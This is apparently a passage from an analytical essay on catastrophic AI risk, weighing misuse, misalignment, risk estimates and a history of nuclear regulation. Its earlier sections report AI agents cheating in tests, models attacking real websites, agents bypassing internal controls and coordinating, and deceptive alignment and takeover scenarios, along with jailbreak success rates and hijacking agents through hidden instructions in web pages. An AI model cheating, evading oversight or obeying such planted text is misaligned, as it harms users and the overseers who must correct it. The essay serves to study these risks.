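Gray Swan runs similar tests for chemical and biological weapons. Single attempts got past GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards 2.9% of the time and Gemini 4 Neon's 6.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have slightly more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after 24 attempts on Astra or 11 on Neon. Attempts are not independent in practice, and a company may notice the pattern and restrict the account. But iAfrica reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

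Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so no company monitors how they are used. Haigh cited AISI's finding that these models trail the best models by four to six months, and expected models with Astra's cyber skills to be openly available during 2027. Attackers can also hijack an honest user's agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads. Given up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against one open model from Nvidia and 2.3% of the time against the most resistant model.

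Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a model's refusals can ever be the main defence, because a harmful request often looks harmless by itself. The same request for a persuasive email could come from someone advertising shoes or someone stealing passwords. They would stop biological weapons at the stage where someone orders materials. They also warn that a model too restricted to find software flaws would be useless to defenders.

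Someone who obtains dangerous advice also needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a biological weapon. Cyberattacks face fewer physical obstacles, but their victims can usually restore systems from backups. Biological weapons are therefore the clearer route from misuse to existential catastrophe, because a pathogen can keep spreading after its maker has lost control of it.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor call misalignment speculative

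Narayanan and Kapoor describe catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that the risk may turn out to be zero once more is known. For example, in early 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2%. The asteroid was either on course for the Earth or it wasn't, and further measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because an estimate of it mostly reflects events that nobody can predict.

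Narayanan and Kapoor think the case for catastrophic misalignment rests on assumptions that research could show to be false. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as it can. They object that nobody would give such a system so much power before it had proved reliable on smaller jobs. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it.

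The comparison with an asteroid is only partly convincing. Researchers may be able to find out whether a particular model has hidden aims. But the danger, like that of nuclear war, also depends on future choices about which models companies build and how much access people give them. A speculative risk also isn't necessarily small.

On the whole, events in 2026 weaken the claim about trust. Gray Swan found two released models that cheated in more than half of its runs, so any earlier tests did not keep those models off the market. Customers may tolerate an agent that sometimes breaks rules if it is useful the rest of the time. Owners also can't shut down a robot for stealing if they don't know about the theft, and OpenAI and Anthropic each took weeks or months to learn of serious misbehaviour.

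Some of the evidence does support Narayanan and Kapoor. Much of the misbehaviour was discovered during development and testing, before the systems controlled anything very important. Companies also reacted once they knew; Anthropic, for example, cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic now rarely cheat in Gray Swan's tests, which is what we would expect if misbehaviour were an ordinary engineering problem.

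Anthropic's four break-ins also look more like accidents than rebellion. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Under this false impression, one model uploaded malicious software to a public library, and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape in the three cases it disclosed in July. The Hugging Face attack is harder to explain as an accident, because OpenAI said that its agents had bypassed internal controls and coordinated their actions.

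None of this settles whether deceptive alignment is a real danger, because a system waiting for a better opportunity would also have behaved well all year.

### Which steps need a transformed economy

The first three steps don't require an economic transformation, because companies already train agents that cheat, sometimes undetected. Greater ability doesn't require one either, because a model can become an expert hacker before many firms find a use for it. Whether the remaining steps require one depends on the kind of catastrophe.

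| Scenario | What it requires | Must AI transform the economy first? |
|---|---|---|
| Major cyberattack | A capable model and poorly defended networks | No |
| Engineered pandemic | A capable model, and a person with materials and laboratory skills | No |
| Sabotage inside an AI company | An agent with access to the company's code and computers | No, one company is enough |
| Lasting AI takeover | Control of computing, energy and probably armed force, despite human resistance | Probably, unless AI advances extremely fast in a few places |

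GDP would give little warning of the first three, because it measures the value of what people produce, not the damage a tool could do. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, the computing for a thousand attacks on networks like Zero Energy would come to $168,000, an amount the American economy produces in about a fifth of a second. GDP would also count the work of repairing the victims' computers as output.

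AI companies already plan for dangers inside a single organisation. Anthropic's risk reporting includes the threat of a model that has powerful access within an organisation and uses it autonomously. An AI company is an especially sensitive setting because its agents help to build later models and could weaken those models' safeguards.

A lasting takeover would need much more, because AI systems run on chips that need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and people provide nearly all of this today. Systems that seized data centres would still have to persuade or coerce the people who run the power stations, or replace them with robots. The shortage of cheap robots and slow construction, which could hold back economic growth, would also hold back this kind of takeover.

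Two developments could bring a takeover closer without much change in GDP. Recursive self-improvement inside a few AI companies might produce systems able to overcome the physical obstacles much faster than people could. Armed forces could also give AI control over weapons while civilian firms were still adopting it slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate treatment.

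A forecast that AI will add only half a percentage point to annual growth is therefore a reason to think a takeover is distant, but almost no reason to think a major cyberattack or an engineered pandemic is distant.

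## How likely a catastrophe must be to justify concern

The steps from a misbehaving agent to a catastrophe yield a probability only once someone estimates how likely each step is. Sceptics often count the places where the argument could fail, while people who are worried multiply the probabilities of the steps or simply state an overall probability.

### Hanania's eight doubts

Hanania finds the arguments for catastrophe fairly compelling but still thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. He argues that a sceptic needs only one correct objection to defeat the argument. If there are ten independent objections, each with a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

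He then lists eight objections of his own, with odds that he admits he made up.

| Objection | Chance it is right |
|---|---|
| Extra intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns, so a superintelligent AI would have little advantage | 25% |
| Alignment, meaning giving AI the right aims, will turn out to be easy | 30% |
| AI will seek power only if someone programs it to | 25% |
| AI will be benevolent, perhaps because reason and morality go together | 10% |
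| AI will find it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around | 10% |
| Powerful AIs will keep one another in check | 10% |
| AI research will stagnate indefinitely | 35% |
| Intelligence is a set of separate abilities, not one general power | 35% |

He puts the chance that all eight objections are wrong at 12%, though he expects that objections he hasn't thought of would lower it. Three of the objections (diminishing returns, stagnation and separate abilities) are reasons to expect AI to have limited power. Those three alone would leave a 32% risk, so his estimate also depends on the chance that AI will be easy to align or well behaved.

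The list doesn't include regulation, and Hanania considers politics only when he asks whether anyone could prevent the catastrophe. He gives a 40% chance that nothing could, and a 40% chance that politics would block any solution. Combined with a 12% chance of catastrophe, this leaves about a 4% chance (0.12 × 0.6 × 0.6) of one that people could prevent. He thinks that is enough for some people to work on the problem, as long as they look for technical fixes and don't lobby for government control of the industry. He cites nuclear power as an example of the harm such fears can do.

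Multiplying the probabilities like this is valid only if the objections are independent. Suppose there are five objections, each with a 40% chance of being right. If they are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.6^5, or about 8%. If they are either all right or all wrong, they amount to one objection, and the chance is 60%. Most real cases are somewhere in between. For example, suppose all five depend on whether AI is easy to control, which has a 50% chance of being true, and are otherwise independent. If AI is easy to control, each objection has a 70% chance of being right, and if it is hard, only 10%. Each objection still has a 40% chance overall, but the chance that all five are wrong is now about 30%.

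Hanania concedes that some of his objections overlap. For example, if AI seeks power only when someone programs it to, that is one way for alignment to be easy. Counting each of his two overlapping pairs as a single objection raises the risk from 12% to 22%. He replies that he could also make the risk look smaller by splitting objections up, listing all the ways to solve alignment. But splitting an objection doesn't make it more likely. If alignment has a 30% chance of being easy, the combined chance of all the ways it could be easy is still 30%. Stagnation also looks much less plausible after the progress of 2026, and dropping that objection as well would bring the risk to 33%.

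An objection can also be right without removing the risk. For instance, even if extra intelligence brings little advantage, millions of copies of a merely clever AI could still be dangerous.

A reader of Hanania's essay pointed out that the same method can give the opposite answer, because there are many ways AI could kill everyone and only one of them has to happen. The sensible response is to consider each route to catastrophe separately, with the doubts that apply to it. Most of Hanania's objections concern an AI with bad aims, so they don't apply to deliberate misuse.

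### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known step-by-step estimate by someone who is worried about AI. Carlsmith, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true, so they can be multiplied even if the premises are not independent.

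| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or hacking | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
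| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives about 5%. In May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He called the original figure highly unstable, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The estimate also leaves out catastrophes that people cause on purpose.

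Some of these inputs now look too low. Companies already compete to sell agents that plan and can hack at an expert level. If the first two premises were certain and nothing else changed, the overall estimate would be about 10%. The later premises are harder to judge from recent events. Carlsmith kept his probability for the fourth premise down partly because he expected smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to respond. The incidents of 2026 are failures of that kind, but it is too early to know whether the response will be good enough.

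### Long chains and hidden assumptions

Breaking an argument into many steps can make the estimated probability too low. Carlsmith mentions that Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so every extra step lowers the result. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, even if most deserved 95%. People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Someone who had just watched AI systems do $1 trillion of damage would probably take the next step more seriously than someone who was only imagining that damage. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a researcher might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

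The opposite mistake is to tell the story in so few steps that its assumptions are hidden. "AI becomes superintelligent and takes over" includes most of Carlsmith's premises, even though it sounds like one event. Hanania compares it to the claim that aliens have visited Earth, which requires at least five things to be true, including that aliens able to cross space are clumsy enough to keep getting caught in blurry photographs. He thinks the side with the elaborate story has the burden of proof. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, since his own scenario feels to him like "a very specific way things could go".

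To check his answer, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent between the versions.

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* allows for great uncertainty in each step and gets a best estimate of about 1.6%. It argues that "means are misleading" when the inputs could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and that the true risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. But the mean is usually the right figure for deciding how much to spend. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, a funder should plan for 10%.

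### What surveys find

For the newest survey, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models, rather than people, to estimate that risk in November 2026. The median answer was 10%. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned experts, forecasters or surveys, so the models are probably repeating what people have written.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports AI experts' estimates, collected in May and June, of the risk that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, their median estimate is 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical work by 2030, the medians are 5% and 10%. If these experts are right, someone who forecasts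 the second scenario should expect about five times as much risk as someone who forecasts the first.

The experts thought smaller disasters much more likely. They gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also uses a low threshold, counting a financial loss of $100 billion as "catastrophic". By Carlsmith's figures, Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion. In late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of such an outcome by 2030.

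The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), questioned 2,778 of them in October 2023. It asked about half of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Most researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority.

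Among researchers asked only about catastrophes in which people fail to control AI, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 47% of those asked the broader question. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so a gap of a few points in such surveys means little. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, notes in its *FAQ* that every respondent also answered a similar question about "extremely bad" outcomes, for which the median was again 5%.

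The choice of people matters far more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average answer of 50.5% to almost the same question before the event began. They had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most people. Critics suspect that the survey of researchers has a milder version of this problem. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but the more worried members of each group may still have been more likely to answer.

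### Why superforecasters and AI specialists disagreed

In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project with 22 participants, in which a worried group put the chance of existential catastrophe at 20% and a sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

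The superforecasters had been too sceptical about AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the tournament's forecasts with the results of four AI benchmarks and competitions. On average, superforecasters had given these results a 9.7% chance, and the specialists 24.6%. For AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

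This doesn't show that the specialists were right about extinction. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including those on subjects such as energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy wasn't clearly related to how much long-term risk they expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers another group, mostly junior AI professionals, who predicted AI research benchmark results for 2025 well. Three quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. But someone can predict a benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about whether people will lose control of AI.

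Superforecasters have since moved much closer to the experts on how important AI will be. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups give about a one-in-three chance that AI will matter as much as electricity by 2040, and about the same chance that it will matter more. They could still disagree about catastrophe. Experts may have entered the field because they already thought AI could change the world, whereas superforecasters tend to start from how often similar events have happened, and no technology has yet caused human extinction.

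Individual experts disagree even more than the groups do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some of these estimates are for extinction and others are for a permanent loss of control.

In 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". "High risk" could mean 10% or 60%. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, has said that anyone who gives such a number is making a "wild guess", as Axios'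 *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports.

### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore estimates of this kind. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from the records of thousands of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid from many small impacts and the known physics. Forecasters of extinction by AI have only their own judgement, because there are no similar past events and no reliable theory.

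A good track record doesn't do much to validate a forecaster's estimates of rare risks either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would call a one-in-a-million risk 1%, overstating it by a factor of ten thousand. Such events are so rare that a common scoring method would need about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster was better. The same method gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to estimate high.

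They also object on political grounds. In their view, a democratic government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They worry that a government that believed in even a 1% risk might stop AI development altogether. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that nobody knows whether some policies would raise or lower the risk. For example, keeping powerful AI in a few hands might make a catastrophe more likely by leaving everyone dependent on those few.

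Their criticism of the numbers is largely right, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. As one reader replied, if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities at least make people accountable for their predictions. This is true of forecasts about AI progress, which people can check within a few years, but much less true of forecasts about extinction.

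### What a 1% risk would justify

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the exact figure. The value of a policy that reduces the risk is

value = p × r × L

Here p is the probability of catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the policy removes, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. If it would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and each life is valued at $1 million, which is low by the standards of rich countries, L is $8,000 trillion, without counting future generations. A 1% risk means an expected loss of $80 trillion. Research that removed a hundredth of the risk, lowering it from 1% to 0.99%, would be worth $800 billion, or about $27 billion a year for thirty years.

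A ban could remove much more of the risk, but it would cost far more. If AI would otherwise add half a percentage point a year to growth, as Cowen expects, a thirty-year ban would cost the world about $290 trillion in lost output. This estimate is based on world output of $120 trillion a year and ignores interest and other growth. The table compares the two policies at different levels of risk.

| Risk of catastrophe | Value of research that removes a hundredth of the risk | Value of a ban that removes all of it |
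|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $8 billion | $0.8 trillion |
| 0.38% (median superforecaster, 2022) | $300 billion | $30 trillion |
| 1% | $800 billion | $80 trillion |
| 5% (median AI researcher, 2023) | $4 trillion | $400 trillion |

At a 1% risk of catastrophe, the research is worth a great deal, but the ban costs more than three times what it gains. The ban breaks even at a risk of about 3.6%, so it would be worth its cost at 5%. That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If each life counted for $5 million, even a 1% risk would justify a perfect ban. But no real ban would remove all the risk, and Hanson would add that a ban might never end. If AI added 2.5 percentage points a year to growth instead of half a point, the output lost to the ban would be about $1,800 trillion.

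The least certain number for research is r, because nobody knows how much risk a billion dollars of research would remove, and some research might achieve nothing. Hanania's doubts about whether anyone could prevent a catastrophe also apply to r. If there is only a 36% chance that prevention is possible, research has to remove nearly three times as much risk in the cases where it can work to have the same expected effect.

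A government can also calculate how high the risk must be to justify a programme's cost, without choosing between 0.38% and 10%. A $10 billion programme that would remove a hundredth of the risk is worth the money if the risk is above about 1 in 8,000. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of arithmetic, but they also want more funding for research on AI's risks, because it would be useful whether or not they are right about AI. They oppose restrictions on AI development.

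## How regulation has stopped technologies before

People who expect regulation to stop AI usually have nuclear power in mind. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated the industry, forecast that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. The share has been about 20% since the late 1980s, as Heninger notes in his AI Impacts essay. Utilities ordered more than 200 reactors but cancelled over 100 of them, and they ordered no more for about thirty years after 1978.

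### How the ratchet works

In a regulatory ratchet, regulators add rules after each alarm and seldom remove them, so costs keep rising. Nuclear power had two especially important alarms. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged cables that operators needed to run the reactors safely. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, though nobody was injured. Both times the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the industry's new regulator, imposed requirements on all plants, including those still under construction. According to *What Can Be Done to Revive the Nuclear Option?* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, the number of regulators' guides to meeting the licensing requirements rose from 11 in 1970 to about 370 by January 1989.

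Some of these rules were overdue. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault, according to Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023). But many rules came when plants were half built, which made them far more expensive to follow. If a pipe has to pass through a beam, an engineer can easily plan the hole in advance. Once the beam is in place, workers have to cut and reinforce it or move the pipe, and other crews may have to wait. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, workers had to report thousands of these conflicts to engineers and wait days or weeks for each approved drawing. In a 1980 study of nuclear construction sites, workers lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, 8 hours to crowding and coordination with other crews, and almost 6 hours redoing work.

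Delay then made plants more expensive to finance. Utilities borrowed heavily to build them, and many states didn't let them charge customers for most of the cost until the plant was running. If a utility pays 10% interest and spreads its spending evenly over construction, interest adds about 40% to the cost of a plant that takes 6.8 years to build, the average for plants that opened in 1971–74. It adds about 115% to the cost of one that takes 14.4 years, the average for plants that opened in 1985. Interest rates rose well above 10% around 1980, and some utilities paid over $1 million a day in interest.

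| When the plant opened | Average cost per kilowatt of capacity | Average years to build |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–74 | $388 | 6.8 |
| 1975–76 | $564 | 8.7 |
| 1981–84 | $1,644 | 13.1 |
| 1985 | $2,693 | 14.4 |
| 1987 | $3,776 | No figure |

GAO did not adjust these costs for inflation. Consumer prices rose about two and a half times over the period, so the real increase was closer to fourfold than tenfold. The increase looks steeper when plants are grouped by the date construction began. Adjusted for inflation, plants begun in the late 1970s cost about nine times as much as those begun in the late 1960s, according to the Institute for Progress.

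As costs rose, utilities cancelled orders, and the industry began to lose its skills. Few manufacturers wanted to keep up the testing and paperwork that nuclear parts require when hardly anyone was buying them. When Georgia Power began building two more reactors at its Vogtle plant in 2013, the contractor was unprepared for nuclear work, and badly placed steel reinforcement caused a six-month delay. The NRC had also decided in 2009, seven years after the manufacturer applied for approval of the design, that the containment building had to withstand an aircraft strike. By 2020 the estimated price had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion, according to *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020). The owners of a similar project in South Carolina gave up in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Results like these discourage new orders, which gives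 the industry fewer chances to relearn how to build reactors.

### How much of the increase came from safety rules

Vogtle's first two reactors show how hard it is to separate the causes. In 1971 Georgia Power planned four reactors there for about $1.3 billion. It stopped work in 1974 because of a recession and weak demand, and cancelled two of them. It started again in 1977, then had to change the design after Three Mile Island. The first reactor opened in 1987, and GAO reported an expected cost of almost $9 billion for the pair. The company attributed $2.2 billion of this to new rules. Georgia's utility commission blamed almost $1 billion on poor management and refused to let the company recover it from customers. Inflation and interest explain much of the rest, but new rules caused some of the delay during which interest built up.

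The Institute for Progress cites a much higher estimate from a 1980 study, which found that regulation raised the cost of a plant by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, from the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, also regards regulation as a major cause, but argues that its effects came in two sudden jumps rather than gradually. The first followed the 1971 Calvert Cliffs court decision, which made regulators review the environmental effects of each plant. Licensing stopped for two years, and plants finished under the new rules cost about 25% more. The second followed the Three Mile Island accident. Reactors under construction at the time and later completed had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones.

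These last figures leave out interest, so high interest rates can't directly explain the second jump. Weak demand could explain part of it, because utilities slowed construction when they no longer needed the electricity, which meant paying engineers and supervisors for longer.

Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to trace the costs more directly. For one standard type of plant, 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules probably contributed to these costs, but so did low morale and poor planning. The researchers could separate the causes only for the containment building, the airtight structure around the reactor. There, safety staff and inspections that interrupted work caused about 30% of the increase between 1976 and 2017. The Institute for Progress misreports this figure as the share of the whole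 plant's cost increase that came from regulation. Direct spending on the containment building was only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant, so the 30% figure doesn't show how much regulation raised the cost of the whole plant.

*Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a report by the government's Energy Information Administration, lists the reasons utilities gave for cancelling reactors. It covers the 100 reactors cancelled by the end of 1982. Utilities could give more than one reason.

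| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 52 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 38 |
| Other power sources had become cheaper | 18 |

The agency thought regulation alone was not a sufficient reason to cancel a plant. But the delay and cost it added could make a plant impossible to finance or more expensive than coal.

Demand grew far more slowly than utilities had expected. It rose by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but by only 2.6% a year over the next decade. Demand doubles in ten years at the first rate and in 27 at the second. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, adds that by the early 1980s utilities had 30% to 41% more capacity than they needed at peak times, against a usual target of 15% to 20%. He also blames the industry for starting to build some reactors with as little as 10%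 of the design complete, and points to a 1978 law that opened electricity generation to competition. In a competitive market, investors have to pay for cost overruns that utilities could once pass on to customers.

Hultman and Koomey (2013) point out that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. This is good evidence that the accident didn't start the industry's decline. Regulation could still have contributed, because the rules had been multiplying since about 1970.

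Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue that the Three Mile Island accident was still decisive. Utilities abandoned 32 reactors mid-construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. They compare the United States with a weighted mix of other countries and estimate that it could have had 200 more reactors today. That seems too high, because it is about twice the number of reactors that utilities cancelled, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the accident from other changes in America around the same time, such as the 1978 law.

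Coal plants provide a rough comparison because they also faced weak demand and high interest rates. Between 1972 and 1982, utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel plants, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. Something particular to nuclear power must explain much of the difference. Regulation is the obvious candidate, but reactors also cost more and took longer to build, which made them riskier when demand was uncertain.

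Regulation was therefore a major cause of the industry's decline, but it can't explain the whole gap between 55.8% and 20%. The reactors that utilities had cancelled by 1982 had about as much capacity as the ones they finished. Completing all of them would have raised the nuclear share to only roughly 40%, so the 1973 forecast also overestimated how much capacity utilities would order.

Cheap natural gas helps explain why the nuclear industry didn't recover later. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger calculates that even if American reactors were as cheap to build as South Korea's, their electricity would cost about as much as electricity from gas.

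### Countries where nuclear power did better

France now gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* describes how France built one standard reactor design repeatedly in the late 1970s and early 1980s, usually in 65 to 90 months, with costs rising only modestly until it moved to more complex designs. South Korea is the only country where costs seem to have fallen steadily, but the figures come from its utility and have not been independently audited.

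The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* covers 349 reactors in seven countries and finds that cost trends varied widely. *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) objects that its "overnight" cost figures are misleading. Such figures assume a plant is built in one night, so they omit the interest that makes delays expensive.

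Researchers at MIT compared recent nuclear projects and concluded that management affects costs more than regulation does. McMahon reports in *3 Reasons Nuclear Power Plants Are More Expensive in the West* that they found costs of $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt in South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates, and over $8,000 in the West. Standard designs and experienced managers help keep costs down. But the effects of management and regulation are hard to separate, because a site is much harder to manage when the rules keep changing.

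Italy and Germany abandoned nuclear power without any ratchet. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum, a year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany's government decided to close its remaining plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the last one shut in 2023.

The suppression of nuclear power may now be weakening in the United States, after more than forty years. Old rules evidently look less acceptable when rich customers badly want the product, and technology companies want nuclear electricity for their data centres. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) describes a steep decline in the federal government's willingness to regulate the nuclear industry. The Belfer Center reports support for nuclear power in both parties and a plan by Microsoft to reopen a plant at Three Mile Island.

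### Heninger's argument that life goes on

Regulation made nuclear power uneconomical in the United States while the rest of society carried on. No nuclear plant started after 1978 opened there until 2023. Heninger asks readers to imagine telling someone this in 1978. That person might have guessed that a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state was coming.

Heninger uses the story against people who think that stopping AI for good would end in disaster. The blogger Scott Alexander, for example, gave at least a 50% chance that a world without AI would be "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. Barnett and another writer, Nora Belrose, predict a worldwide police state, a prediction that depends partly on research moving to countries with looser rules. Heninger replies that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that these clusters are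 hard to create and usually don't reappear abroad if regulation crushes them. He also thinks preventing an invention is easier than stopping countries from copying one that already exists.

The nuclear case supports the first part of this argument well. Americans got their electricity from coal and gas instead, and few noticed the loss. But Heninger estimates that generating a fifth of the country's electricity with cheaper nuclear power instead of coal would save $16 billion a year, about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. It would also prevent around 20,000 early deaths a year from air pollution.

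Heninger's argument about innovation is less secure. Heninger says that countries building reactors today still use designs from before 1970. This is true of the basic types, but the new reactors at Vogtle have a cooling system that needs much less help from operators. Their manufacturer developed it while American construction was stopped. South Korea also became a leading builder after the American industry declined.

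Heninger's title, *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, compares two possible outcomes if governments stopped AI. It does not compare stopping AI with failing to stop it. He calls suppression "normal" for a frightening technology but says most technologies escape it. Most of his historical cases lasted about 50 years, so they provide little evidence about whether a ban could last for centuries.

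### Other technologies that people held back

Some of Heninger's other examples are weaker than nuclear power. He mentions that nobody has cloned the most effective soldiers, but an army would have to wait about twenty years for the clones to grow up, so probably no army was tempted.

Geoengineering is a better example. One version would spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at a thousandth of that. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has stopped even small outdoor experiments. Laws had played little part in this when the paper was written in 2023, but Tennessee and Florida have since banned the practice. Research that doesn't require outdoor experiments has continued. After the editor of a major climate journal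 broke the taboo on the subject, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first Covid challenge trial took place only after several vaccines had been approved. Ethics boards have kept the method rare, though Heninger overstates this a little in writing that regulation has made challenge trials almost non-existent. Researchers ran at least 60 of them between 1970 and 2018. Vaccine research as a whole has gone ahead with ordinary trials.

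Heninger's claim that China arrested the only researcher to have genetically modified humans is true only of changes that a person's children could inherit. The researcher, He Jiankui, announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Doctors can legally edit some of a patient's own blood cells to treat sickle cell disease, because those changes don't pass to the next generation. Most countries have therefore limited heritable gene editing but allowed the non-heritable kind.

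Biological weapons show that a treaty may not stop a country from developing a technology it has agreed to ban. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against them and then secretly expanded its programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. No country openly has such a programme today, so the treaty and the taboo against these weapons have had some effect, but for two decades they failed to stop one of the countries most able to build them.

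The outcome for genetically modified crops has depended on the country. Farmers in the United States adopted them quickly from 1996, and they now account for more than 90% of American maize, soybeans and cotton. The European Union stopped approving new ones for several years around 2000, and the only one its farmers grow commercially is a type of insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Yet Europe imports millions of tonnes of modified soybeans a year to feed its animals. European law kept most of these crops out of Europe's fields, but it didn't stop companies from developing them or Europeans from benefiting from them.

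### England's ban on exporting textile machinery

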